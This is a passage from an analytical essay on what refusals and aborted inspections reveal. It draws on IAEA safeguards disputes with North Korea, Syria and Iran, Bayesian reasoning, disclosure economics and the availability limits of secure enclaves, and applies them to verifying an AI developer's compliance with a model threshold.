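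The agency never requested a special inspection in Syria, so the Board did not reach the "essential and urgent" step. Officials may have been wary because North Korea had announced its departure from the NPT within five weeks of such a request. Instead, the agency built a case from samples, satellite images, procurement records and intelligence that governments had given it. In May 2011 the Director General, Yukiya Amano, concluded that the building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared.

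On 9 June 2011 the Board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to find Syria in non-compliance for building an undeclared reactor and failing to supply its design. It reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action.

The Board had found that North Korea was refusing access but left the underlying question open, whereas in Syria's case it answered that question. Its resolution also omitted Amano's "very likely" and treated the reactor as a fact. Syria's refusals left the other evidence without a convincing answer, which is roughly how an adverse inference works, but the Board did not name them as the breach.

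In 2024, while Bashar al-Assad was still president, Syria allowed inspectors to sample the three other places. The agency reported in September 2025 that samples from one of them contained a significant number of processed natural uranium particles. Some of the particles were consistent with turning uranium ore concentrate into uranium oxide, a step in making fuel for a reactor of the suspected type. The new authorities who took over after Assad fell in December 2024 told the agency that they had no information to explain the particles, and they let inspectors return to the place for more samples in June 2025.

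### Iran: the finding of June 2025 and the loss of access

The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Inspectors had found traces of uranium at places Iran had never declared as nuclear sites, and the breach was Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully and on time with the agency's questions about them. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, named three of the places as Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, and reported the Board's complaint that Iran had repeatedly failed to offer technically credible explanations.

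Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), the Iranian news site Tabnak's condensed version of a later agency report, describes what followed. The agency stopped its verification work when the attacks began, and at the end of June it withdrew all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

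The inspections therefore ended before Iran refused anything. In the terms used for Alder and Birch, the inspectors first aborted by leaving, and the abort became a refusal as Iran declined repeated requests to let them return.

Some access did resume. In September 2025 the agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspections. The IAEA (2025) reported that by November Iran had admitted inspectors to almost all the undamaged facilities in Tehran, but to none of the bombed ones. Iran had not sent the report it owed on the bombed facilities and the material in them. On 20 November the Board called on Iran to cooperate fully, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement in response (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).

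In January 2026 the agency warned Iran that, without information and access, it would be unable to conclude that Iran had not diverted declared material. Iran answered that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards legally unenforceable and practically impossible. The agency then saw regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of the entrances to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. Iran declined the agency's request to enter the complex. On 28 February American and Israeli forces attacked again, and the agency again stopped its work.

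### What the Board found about the refusals

Journalists have given different accounts of what the Board decided next. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2026 because it refused to open the bombed sites. According to *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times, the finding predates the war and concerns the uranium traces at undeclared places, while access to the bombed sites is a separate standoff.

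The text of the June 2026 resolution, in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), mostly supports Reuters' account. In the second paragraph, the Board "recalls" that Iran's failures over undeclared material and places constitute non-compliance, so it was repeating its finding of the year before. In the third, which deals with the later refusals, the Board regrets Iran's "continued failure to remedy its non-compliance over the past 12 months" and counts the missing information and access for declared material as part of that failure. In the fourth, it repeats, under Article 19, that the agency cannot verify that there has been no diversion.

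The Board thus linked the refusals to its earlier finding of non-compliance but made no new finding about the bombed sites. A reader could easily interpret this as the Association did. IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) also describes the September resolution as reaffirming findings from both June 2025 and June 2026.

| Resolution | Vote (for, against, abstaining) | Undeclared places | Declared material after the strikes |
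|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | 19–3–11 | Finds non-compliance | None; the strikes had not begun |
| 10 June 2026 | 21–3–10 | Recalls the finding | Counts missing information and access as failure to remedy; repeats that the agency cannot verify |
| 9 September 2026 | 23–3–8 | Reports the earlier resolutions to the Security Council | Expresses concern about missing information and access; renews the call to remedy |

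Because the Board combined the two matters, Iran can complain that it is answering for the consequences of a war under a finding that the Board made before the war. A separate finding would have forced the Board to decide whether the attacks excused any of the refusals. Likewise, if Alder had already caught Birch withholding records and Birch later refused a test, a judge would do better to rule on the refusal separately and date each finding.

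In Iran's case, the Board took almost fifteen months to make the report that Article XII.C requires. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) reproduces a joint statement in which the United States, Britain, France and Germany listed five meetings, from June 2025 to June 2026, at which the Board had held back to give Iran time. They said the September resolution had one narrow purpose, which was to carry out a duty that the Board had put off. Paragraph 19 also sets no fixed length for a state's opportunity to reassure the Board, and the Board was far more patient with Iran than it had been with North Korea.

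The referral does not impose sanctions. Russia and China voted against it and can veto Security Council action. UN sanctions on Iran had already returned in 2025, as the Arms Control Association notes, so the referral added little pressure. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, called the resolution "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

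### Iran's reasons, and the replies

Iran denies that it is refusing. On the day of the September vote, its ambassador, Najafi (2026), told the Board in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* that safe access to the bombed facilities was "materially impossible". He said the agency had withdrawn its own inspectors for safety and could hardly blame Iran for making the same judgment. He also said that Iran had suspended nothing and was unable to perform its duties, and he cited two rules of treaty law, one for duties that events have made impossible to perform and one for a fundamental change of circumstances.

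The last claim is hard to reconcile with the July 2025 law under which Iran suspended cooperation. The two legal rules are also narrow. The first applies when something essential to performing the treaty has disappeared or been destroyed, and a tunnel that is dangerous to enter still exists. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected both arguments when Hungary used them to try to escape a treaty with Slovakia on building dams. Iran's practical point is stronger, because facilities that two countries have bombed twice, and that one of them still threatens, are dangerous for inspectors.

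Danger explains why Iran would keep people away from a damaged site, but the Board also wants written information about the material, which Iran could send without anyone entering a tunnel. Iran objects to this for a different reason. Its officials have complained that what inspectors learn can help an attacker choose targets. The agency must protect confidential information, but the standard agreement allows it to pass specific details to the Board. In November 2025 the Board asked for reports on Iran's uranium, including where Iran keeps it. The United States, which has bombed Iran's nuclear programme, sits on the Board and would receive those reports.

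Najafi also argued that Article XII.C requires credible and verifiable evidence of a breach, and that the agency had never reported the diversion of even one gram. But a finding under Article XII.C does not require diversion. The article covers "any non-compliance", and in 1993 the Board applied it to a refusal of access without finding any diversion. Najafi is right that the Board has not found that Iran diverted anything, so people who call the referral proof of a weapons programme are claiming more than the Board did.

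In response to the safety argument, Grossi told Iran again in October 2026 that it cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. He has also said he is ready to address Iran's legitimate concerns about safety and security, and he suggested to the Security Council that the two sides revisit the Cairo agreement. Blix took a similar position in 1993. Both men treated a danger or a secret as a reason to change how an inspection is done, but not to forgo it.

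The four Western governments emphasised the chances Iran had not taken. In their September speech, they said that more time alone was unlikely to change anything. Neither the speech nor the June resolution mentions the strikes. Iran's foreign ministry objected to the same omission in the September text. In Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026), the ministry's spokesman says that what the Board calls non-compliance stems from the American and Israeli attacks.

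That claim does not hold for the original finding, which the Board made before the bombing began. It is partly true for the bombed sites, and the United States sponsored a resolution about a loss of access that it had helped to cause. An agreement between Alder and Birch should state that if Alder's own conduct made a test unsafe, Alder cannot count the missing result against Birch until a neutral party has offered a safe way to run the test again.

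The agency's report of 13 November 2026 did not resolve the dispute. Inspectors had visited the undamaged Bushehr power station in September and October, but Iran had not let them into the other facilities they had asked to visit. Grossi urged Iran to take "incremental steps" towards the inspectors' return (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). Six days later, the four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" at a Board meeting (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*). Najafi replied that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to Iran's state broadcaster (Press TV, 2026, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*).

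### How the suspicions turned out

North Korea's nuclear test in October 2006 does not settle Blix's question, though it makes the 1993 refusal look like concealment. North Korea unloaded much more fuel from its reactor in 1994 and said in 2003 that it had extracted the plutonium, so it could have built the bomb without any of the undeclared material that inspectors suspected in 1993. As far as anyone outside North Korea knows, inspectors never took the samples they wanted from the two sites, and nobody has confirmed that the sites held the evidence.

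The processed uranium later found at a place Syria had kept closed for years bears more directly on the original suspicion. It fits the agency's view that Dair Alzour was a reactor and fits badly with Syria's claim that it was a missile site. It also gives Syria an obvious motive for refusing access, but it does not show how far Syria had got or what it meant to do with the reactor.

Iran's case remains open. By the end of May 2025, the agency had concluded that Iran used undeclared nuclear material at the undeclared places as part of a structured programme that lasted until the early 2000s. But nobody outside Iran can say what the situation is at the bombed sites. The agency estimated that just before the strikes Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. It believes that more than 200 kilograms of this uranium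 remain at one site, but it has not been able to check.

Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing began. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains any nuclear material.

Even if the suspicions about North Korea and Syria were correct, with Iran's case still pending, these cases do not show that governments which refuse the IAEA are usually hiding something. In each of them, inspectors had physical evidence before the dispute over access came to a head: plutonium that did not match its waste in North Korea, and uranium particles in Syria and at undeclared places in Iran. Refusals by countries with nothing suspicious in their samples rarely reach the Board, and those that end in a quiet compromise leave little public trace. The Board's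 findings therefore cover governments that were already under strong suspicion, and cannot show how much the refusal added to the evidence.

The result also depends on which cases are included. Adding Iraq, which obstructed inspectors for years and turned out in 2003 to have no weapons stockpiles, would lower the proportion of refusing governments found to be cheating. Even a perfect record would prove little with so few cases. If all three governments in a random sample of three refusals proved to be cheating, the true share of cheats among those who refuse could still plausibly be as low as 37 per cent, because a share of that size would produce three out of three about one time in twenty.

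## Working out how much a refusal reveals

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives a way to calculate how much a refusal adds to the other evidence. The IAEA's cases could not show this. The calculation needs the probability of a violation as estimated before the abort, the share of violators that abort, and the share of compliant parties that abort. A violation here means a breach of the main limit, such as operating a model above the threshold.

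### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule is easiest to use with odds:

odds of violation after the abort = odds before it × (share of violators that abort ÷ share of compliant parties that abort)

Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the likelihood ratio. Suppose Alder sees a 10% chance that Birch's model is over the threshold, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that half of violators abort, but only 2% of compliant parties do. The likelihood ratio is 50 ÷ 2, or 25, so the odds rise to 25 to 9 and the chance of a violation to about 74%.

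Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 parties like Birch, 100 are violators and 50 of them abort. The other 900 are compliant and 18 of them abort. Alder sees 68 aborts, 50 of them from violators.

If 20% of compliant parties abort, there are 180 compliant aborts alongside the same 50 from violators, and the chance that an abort comes from a violator falls to about 22%. An accuser who argues only that cheats refuse inspections therefore ignores how often compliant parties refuse too. Even if SIPRI is right that every cheat would refuse, an abort would raise the chance of a violation to just 36% when 20% of compliant parties also abort.

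Compliant parties abort either because their equipment fails, at the honest failure rate q, or because they refuse for reasons such as secrecy or safety, at the innocent refusal rate h. The share that aborts is roughly q plus h. If both rates are 1%, the share is 2%, as in the first example. If q is 1% and h is 19%, the share is 20%, as in the second. In that case, more reliable processors would hardly help Alder, which would do better to remove Birch's reasons for refusing.

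The table shows how the answer changes with Alder's starting point, if half of all violators abort.

| Share of compliant parties that abort | Likelihood ratio | Chance of violation after an abort, starting from 1% | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25 | 20% | 74% | 96% |
| 5% | 10 | 9% | 53% | 91% |
| 20% | 2.5 | 2% | 22% | 71% |
| 50% | 1 | 1% | 10% | 50% |

The mismatched plutonium samples had already given the IAEA's Board reason to suspect North Korea when it considered the case, so that case belongs well toward the right side of this table. A routine quarterly test of a developer that nobody suspects belongs on the left, where the same refusal leaves a violation unlikely.

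An abort can rarely prove a violation on its own. Suppose a judge takes "beyond reasonable doubt" to mean a 95% chance of a violation. Starting from 10%, Alder would need a likelihood ratio of 171. Even if every violator aborted, the abort would meet that standard only if fewer than 0.6% of compliant parties aborted as well. If the judge needs only to find a violation more likely than not, a ratio above 9 is enough.

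Repeated aborts by the same party can strengthen the evidence of noncompliance. At a likelihood ratio of 2.5, one abort raises Alder's estimate of the probability that Birch is noncompliant from 10% to 22%, a second raises it to 41% and a third to 63%. But these figures hold only if each abort has a separate cause. If Birch refuses three times because of one unresolved dispute over trade secrets, Alder learns almost nothing more from the second and third refusals. The same is true of three crashes caused by one faulty machine.

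Nobody has reliable figures for how often violators and compliant parties refuse arms inspections, because there have been too few refusals and many remain unexplained. Economists have instead asked what a party would choose to reveal if it knew how others would interpret its silence.

### The unravelling argument

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, each studied a seller who knows more about a product than the customers do and who may keep quiet but cannot lie. Both concluded that the seller ends up revealing everything, good or bad.

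Suppose the enclave gives Birch's model a safety score from 1 to 5, where 5 is safest and every score is equally likely. Birch sees the score first and decides whether to release it. Birch wants Alder's estimate of the model's safety to be as high as possible. If Alder sees no score, it assumes the score is the average of those Birch might be hiding.

| Scores that Alder thinks Birch might hide | Alder's estimate if Birch is silent | Scores that Birch would rather release |
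|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | None; with a 1, Birch gains nothing either way |

If Alder took silence to mean an average model, Birch would release a 4 or a 5 to show that its model was better than average. Alder can work this out, so it lowers its estimate for a silent Birch to 2. Birch would then want to release a 3, so Alder lowers its estimate again. This continues until silence can only mean a 1.

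The same thing happens with any number of scores. Birch hides a score only if Alder's estimate of a silent party is at least as high. But that estimate is the average of the hidden scores, which is lower than the best of them unless they are all equal. Whoever has the best hidden score therefore gains by releasing it.

A vague statement doesn't help the seller either. Grossman imagines a box that holds up to 100 apples and a seller who labels it "at least six". A customer should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". The same reasoning applies when choosing what the enclave outputs. If Birch decided after the run to release only the words "under 50", Alder should suspect that the result was 49. But if the two companies had agreed beforehand that every run would release only a pass or a fail, Alder could infer nothing from the missing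 detail.

Grossman applies similar reasoning to sellers who cannot prove quality at the time of sale but can promise to pay if the product breaks. Customers take anything less than a full warranty as a sign that the seller is trying to mislead them. A developer that says it cannot permit a test could likewise accept liability for whatever a later test finds. Reluctance to do so would be further evidence against it.

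Milgrom notes that the mathematics also allows an outcome in which the buyer resolves to ignore whatever the salesman reports, so the salesman has no reason to report anything useful. Milgrom dismisses this outcome as unreasonable because a buyer would hardly ignore precise information about a purchase. International bodies are less predictable. The Security Council took no action when the IAEA reported Syria to it, and a government that expects the same response has little to gain by opening its sites.

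### What the argument assumes

Unravelling requires Birch to know its result, since otherwise it can't hide bad scores and release good ones. Unravelling also requires that disclosure not harm Birch. If a test puts valuable secrets at risk, the harm to Birch may outweigh the benefit of a good score, in which case safe developers will refuse along with dangerous ones. Finally, disclosures must be truthful. An enclave helps a lot with this because attestation shows Alder which code produced the score, though not whether Birch loaded the right model.

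Finally, the audience must know that a result exists. Milgrom assumes that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", so the buyer always notices when the salesman conceals something. He suggests that future models could drop this assumption.

The assumption fails whenever a party can plausibly claim to have nothing to disclose. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of Alberto Gonzales, the American attorney general who repeatedly told senators that he could not recall. His motives were still unclear a decade later. A witness who has forgotten and one who is hiding something give the same answer. The senators were unsure both about what had happened and about what Gonzales knew, and unravelling stops working when this second uncertainty is present. Alder has the same difficulty when Birch blames a processor, because Alder does not know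 whether there was ever a score to report.

### Concealment behind genuine failures

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold news, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing the company's future earnings. One reason he gave was that investors can't be sure the manager has any news. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, sets out the version of the model that Jung and Kwon developed in 1988. In it, there is some probability that a manager has no information, and a manager with none cannot prove it. A manager with bad news can therefore stay silent and pass for one with no news.

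A genuine crash is equivalent to Birch having no news. In this example, scores run from 0, the most dangerous, to 1, the safest, and every score is equally likely. The run fails by accident with probability q. Otherwise Birch sees the score and either releases it or pretends that the machine broke. Alder cannot tell a real failure from a false one, so it assigns every party without a result the average score of all such parties.

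Birch will release any score above Alder's estimate and hide any score below it. The cut-off, T, therefore equals that estimate, and Birch is indifferent between releasing and hiding a score of exactly T.

The group without results has two parts. Genuine failures make up a share q of all runs, and their average score would have been 1/2. Hidden scores make up a share (1 − q)T, and because they lie between 0 and T, their average is T/2. Alder's estimate is the weighted average of the two:

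T = [q × 1/2 + (1 − q)T × T/2] ÷ [q + (1 − q)T]

Multiplying both sides by the second bracket and collecting the terms gives a quadratic equation:

(1 − q)T² + 2qT − q = 0

Its positive solution is (√q − q) ÷ (1 − q), which simplifies to:

T = √q ÷ (1 + √q)

The total share of runs without a result is q + (1 − q)T, and putting in the value of T reduces this to √q.

If 1% of runs fail by accident, √q is 0.1 and T is about 0.09, so the parties with the worst 9% of scores pretend that their machines broke. In total, 10% of runs produce no result. Nine out of ten apparent accidents are deliberate, even though every machine has the same 1% chance of failing by accident.

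| Honest failure rate q | Worst scores hidden | Runs without a result | Share of those that are deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 1% | 99% |
| 1% | 9% | 10% | 90% |
| 4% | 17% | 20% | 80% |
| 25% | 33% | 50% | 50% |

Because of the square root, better hardware reduces concealment slowly. To halve the share of missing results, engineers must cut the honest failure rate to a quarter of its previous level. The last column shows that the proportion of crashes that are fake is highest for the most reliable machines. Fewer parties fake a crash when machines are reliable, but genuine crashes fall by a larger proportion, so a crash is stronger evidence against the party that reports it. The model takes the honest failure rate as given, so the rate has to be measured on real hardware.

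Alder's estimate of 0.09 is harsh on a party whose machine really did break. Its model would have scored 0.5 on average, and Alder treats it almost as if it had the worst possible score. But Smith points to a 2011 result by Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer that no pattern of concealment could justify an estimate lower than Alder's, which is the one in this equilibrium. A rule that assigned the worst score to every missing result would therefore be too severe as an estimate, and its drafter would have to defend it as a deterrent.

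Smith shows that if scores follow a bell curve, the share of parties that disclose depends only on the honest failure rate, not on how good the scores usually are or how widely they vary. A developer known for safe models would fake crashes as often as a careless one, because Alder expects more of it and would be disappointed by a middling score. Alder therefore can't rank developers by how often their tests crash, though it should still think a violation less likely when the crash comes from a developer known for safe models.

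The model probably overstates concealment in a long relationship. It assumes that the party cares only about Alder's estimate after one test, and that faking a crash carries no penalty. Smith reports that company managers disclose bad news more often than such models can explain, perhaps because they want a reputation for openness or fear lawsuits. Birch faces a test every three months, so it also has a reputation to protect. Penalties for aborting would reduce concealment further.

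### Hiding a score that breaks no rule

A deliberate abort isn't necessarily a violation. In the model, Birch fakes a crash because the score would disappoint Alder, but a disappointing score may be legal. How strongly an abort indicates a breach of the main limit depends on where the agreement sets that limit.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs end without a result, about 10 because of honest failures (a 1% rate) and 90 because parties deliberately aborted to hide low scores. If the worst 10% of scores break the limit, there are 100 violators, and 91 of the 100 missing results belong to them. An abort is then strong evidence of a violation. If only the worst 2% of scores break the limit, all 20 violators are among the missing results, but so are about 70 compliant parties hiding a low score and 10 whose machines failed. The chance that an abort comes from a violator is then only 20%, even though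 90% of the aborts are deliberate.

Alder and Birch could avoid much of this problem by having the enclave release only a pass or a fail. A compliant party with a poor score would then have no reason to withhold its result, because its pass would look like any other. Smith works through an example with three possible results and finds that a manager who has news hides only the worst one. With two results, every party that fails would report a crash and every party that passes would release the result. If 2% of parties are violators and 1% of runs fail by accident, 1,000 runs would produce about 30 missing results, 20 of them from violators. The chance that a missing result came from a violator would rise from 20% to 67%.

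The drawback is that Alder learns less from completed runs. It could not see that Birch's models had risen from 20 to 45 over a year, which might be the most useful warning it could get. The two companies would have to decide whether early warning matters more than clear aborts.

Some faking will continue under either design unless the agreement penalises it or someone can identify false crashes. If everyone released every result they had, Alder would know that any missing results were genuine crashes and would estimate them as average. The party with the worst result could then do better by faking a crash.

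### Why a blind abort reveals less

Milgrom calls a piece of news neutral if it is equally likely whatever the truth is. A completely blind abort is neutral because if Birch has no idea how its model will score, it cannot abort more often when the score would be bad. Violators and compliant parties then abort at the same rate, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and Alder's estimate stays at 10%.

Birch probably has some idea of how its model will score, since it has run its own tests. Suppose these tests flag 80% of the models that are over the threshold and wrongly flag 10% of those that are under it, and suppose Birch refuses Alder's test whenever its own tests flag the model. The likelihood ratio is then 8, and a refusal raises Alder's estimate of the probability that the model is over the threshold from 10% to 47%. If Birch could see the enclave's result before deciding whether to abort, it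 would abort every time the model failed, and the only aborts after a pass would be honest technical failures, which we assume happen 1% of the time. An abort would then raise Alder's estimate from 10% to 92%.

The rule for aborts should depend on what the party could have known. An enclave that releases the result to both companies at once makes it harder for Birch to avoid a bad score, but leaves Alder with weaker evidence when Birch does abort. That seems a good tradeoff for Alder, because it gets more completed tests. Alder can make the score even harder for Birch to predict by using tasks that differ from the ones developers usually test themselves on.

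If nothing leaves the enclave until the end of the run, Birch knows no more after forty minutes than it did at the start, so Alder learns no more from a withdrawal than it would have from a refusal. A withdrawal can reveal more if the run leaks information, for instance because a model that does well at the tasks takes noticeably longer to finish. The same is true at a physical site, where a government that sends inspectors away halfway through has seen which rooms they were heading for.

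Governments usually know what is in their own buildings, so when they refuse an inspection, they mostly know what it would find. But they may not know what a previous government did. Syria's new authorities could not explain the uranium particles, so if they had refused to let inspectors return, their refusal would have been weaker evidence about the old reactor than the Assad government's refusals were.

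If Birch aborts verification without knowing its score, it may still breach its duty to permit verification. Not knowing the score affects only what Alder can infer about the model.

### Whether people read silence this way

Unravelling works only if the audience draws the sceptical conclusion and the party with bad news expects it to. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, tested both conditions in a laboratory. One player, the sender, received a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to the other player, the receiver, or leave the report blank, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number and earned more the closer the guess was to the truth, while the sender earned more the higher the guess was. This is almost exactly the game in the table of five scores, without machine failures, so in theory a blank report should mean a 1.

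The senders showed high numbers and withheld low ones, so unravelling was incomplete. When the experimenters asked players what they expected of each other, senders predicted the receivers' guesses accurately on average, and those who expected high guesses withheld more. Many receivers were not sceptical enough of blank reports and guessed too high. Their stated beliefs suggest that they misjudged which numbers senders were hiding. This happened when receivers did not get repeated feedback on what the blank reports had concealed.

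For example, suppose senders hide every 1 and 2 and show every other number. The hidden numbers then average 1.5. A receiver who guesses 2 when a report is blank is too high by only half a point on average, but that guess makes a sender with a 1 better off hiding it and a sender with a 2 no worse off.

In *Complex Disclosure*, the same three economists later ran a variant in which senders could not stay silent. Senders had to report the number truthfully, but they could present it as a long string of figures that the receiver had to add up. They chose complicated reports more than half the time and benefited because receivers made systematic mistakes. A rule that punishes missing results may lead parties to produce results that are complete but hard to interpret, so the agreement should also specify the format of the output.

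Film studios make a similar choice with far more money at stake. They normally show a film to critics before its release but sometimes withhold it, which economists call a cold opening. Moviegoers who notice the lack of reviews could conclude that the studio expected bad ones. They would usually be right, since Camerer and Lovallo note that unreviewed films tend to be below average in quality.

In *To Review or Not to Review*, Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012) studied 1,303 widely released films. Cold openings, in which a studio withholds a film from critics before release, were associated with 10 to 30 per cent more domestic box office revenue and with signs that fans were disappointed. Both findings are consistent with some moviegoers assuming that an unreviewed film is average. But studios may withhold films that would sell well without reviews, such as horror films with a loyal audience,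 and the economists acknowledge that this selection may affect their results.

An earlier version of *To Review or Not to Review*, covering 856 films, found that cold opening (releasing a film without first showing it to critics) raised domestic revenue by 15 per cent, but brought no such gain abroad or in DVD sales. Reviews are usually available by the time a film reaches those markets, so the advantage disappears once audiences can read them. If cold-opened films had more popular appeal, one might expect them to do better on DVD too, though foreign audiences and DVD buyers may have different tastes.

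That version also estimated that moviegoers follow the chain of reasoning for one or two steps. Studios seem to expect more of them, because they withheld only 7 per cent of the films from critics before release. Conversable Economist's *Let Critics See the Movie in Advance* (2012) puts the share in the later set at about a tenth. If the extra revenue is real, studios could have profited by withholding more films, but they apparently overestimated how sceptical moviegoers would be.

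The laboratory senders judged their audience correctly and exploited it, whereas the studios overestimated theirs and disclosed more than they needed to. Birch will similarly decide based on what it expects Alder to conclude, which may not be what Alder would actually conclude.

### How expert inspectors may differ

Professional inspectors are unlikely to make the moviegoers' mistake in its simplest form. They know that a state that refuses access may be hiding something, they discuss the case with colleagues for months, and their governments employ analysts to consider the worst case. When North Korea refused access to two sites in 1993, the IAEA didn't assume that the country or the sites were average.

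Inspectors lack the feedback that might correct their errors. A moviegoer finds out within two hours whether an unreviewed film is bad, but the IAEA did not sample the three places that Syria had kept closed until 2024, and it may never sample the two North Korean sites. Inspectors may spend a whole career without learning what most refusals concealed, so experience alone cannot teach them how suspicious to be.

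Inspectors could also be too suspicious. In the laboratory, every blank report was a choice and nobody had an innocent reason to send one, so a receiver who assumed the worst could be only slightly wrong. In a real inspection, compliant parties may have secrets to protect or broken machines, and the same assumption may be badly wrong. Between rivals, excessive suspicion seems at least as likely as naivety, because each side's analysts have more to lose by missing a violation than by suspecting one that isn't there. The experiment and the film study can't show how common it is.

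Inspectors also do not usually decide what happens after a refusal. Governments do, and they may understand what the refusal suggests but still do nothing, because the refusing state is an ally or because acting would be expensive. If Alder does nothing, it makes no difference to Birch whether Alder understood the refusal.

Alder can reduce Birch's uncertainty by publishing in advance what it will infer from each kind of abort and how it will respond. In laboratory experiments, senders who expected receivers to be sceptical of missing information withheld less. A published rule could therefore discourage refusals before Alder has to apply it, provided Birch believes Alder will follow through.

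## Telling a machine failure from a deliberate stop

A published rule can treat a crash more leniently than a withdrawal only if someone can tell the two apart. Birch blames a faulty processor for the run that stopped after forty minutes, but nobody can determine from the enclave whether that is true. The enclave's makers designed it to keep data secret and unaltered, but they never promised that it would keep running.

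### What the chip makers promise

Security engineers distinguish confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the data), integrity (outsiders cannot change it) and availability (the system keeps working). Enclaves provide confidentiality and integrity. In a white paper on its SEV-SNP enclaves, AMD (2020) assumes that the hypervisor, the program that shares out a physical machine among its users, may be malicious. AMD still guarantees that the hypervisor can stop an enclave at any time, and the enclave cannot prevent this. Otherwise a customer's program could take over the machine. AMD does not guarantee a minimum running time, because a malicious hypervisor could refuse to run the enclave at all.

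Intel also treats attacks that deny service to the enclave as out of scope for TDX, its own version. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026), a review that Google carried out with Intel, explains that the host can deny the enclave the resources it needs. AI models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have the same limit. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing*, an unofficial set of technical notes, NVIDIA's protections do not cover a host that refuses to run the enclave, because "the host can always crash the system".

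Birch, which rents the machine, can therefore stop Alder's test. So can the cloud company that owns the machine and anyone who controls the building's power or network.

Attestation doesn't help much after a stop. On Intel's chips, software inside the enclave has to request the signed report, so an enclave that has stopped can't request one.

Sometimes a program stops because its memory protection worked. AMD designed SEV-SNP so that a program reading its own memory gets either the last value it wrote or an error, so the program may halt if someone interferes with that memory. Such an error record would point to whoever controls the host software, who may not be Birch.

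The protection can also fail while the run continues. Swidowski and colleagues found one flaw that let the hypervisor take over an enclave completely and four that could leak confidential memory. Intel has since fixed all five. On an unpatched machine, an operator might have read the score before ending the run, even if the abort seemed to have been made without knowing it. Intel's attestation includes version numbers for the security components, so Alder can decline to start a test on a machine that lacks the fixes.

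### How often machines fail honestly

Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models gives a starting point for estimating how often genuine failures occur. During 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, or about 2 per 100,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour). If failures occur at a constant rate and any one of them stops the whole run, Meta's figure implies the following chances for tests of different sizes.

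| Test | GPU-hours | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 8 GPUs for 40 minutes | 5 | 0.01% |
| 8 GPUs for a day | 192 | 0.4% |
| 64 GPUs for three days | 4,608 | 9% |
| 512 GPUs for a week | 86,016 | 82% |

If Alder's test ran on eight GPUs, the chance of a genuine failure in the first forty minutes was about one in 10,000. Deliberate stops that early may also be rare, so the low failure rate does not make it 99.99% certain that Birch stopped the run. If one party in 1,000 would stop a test in its first forty minutes, deliberate stops outnumber accidents by about ten to one, but if only one in 100,000 would, accidents outnumber deliberate stops by the same margin.

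Training figures may overstate the problem for evaluations, because training ties thousands of GPUs together and one bad chip halts them all. An evaluation consists of separate tasks, so evaluators can often repeat the one that failed. Meta also restarted its training after each interruption and finished the model. If an agreement let tests resume after interruptions, far fewer results would be lost than the table suggests.

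Other differences push the rate up. Meta trained without enclaves, which add encryption and extra software that can fail. When NVIDIA first released confidential computing for its Hopper GPUs, the release notes listed a crash specific to that mode. The system encrypts data travelling between the main processor and the GPU, and each encryption uses a number that must not repeat under the same key. When the numbers run out, the application crashes. According to the notes, the system also could not change keys during a run, so users had to shut down and relaunch to get new ones. NVIDIA may have fixed both problems since, but a crash like this is not caused by worn-out hardware, and Meta's count could not have included it.

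Alder and Birch should therefore measure the failure rate on the machines they mean to use, using an openly available model so that the trials reveal no secrets. They would need about 300 trial runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of runs fail, and about 750 to show that fewer than 0.4% do. Measuring the rate matters because, in the model of concealment behind genuine failures, the share of runs without a result is √q, where q is the true failure rate. That share is about 6% if q is 0.4% and 30% if q is 9%.

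### Evidence about a single stop

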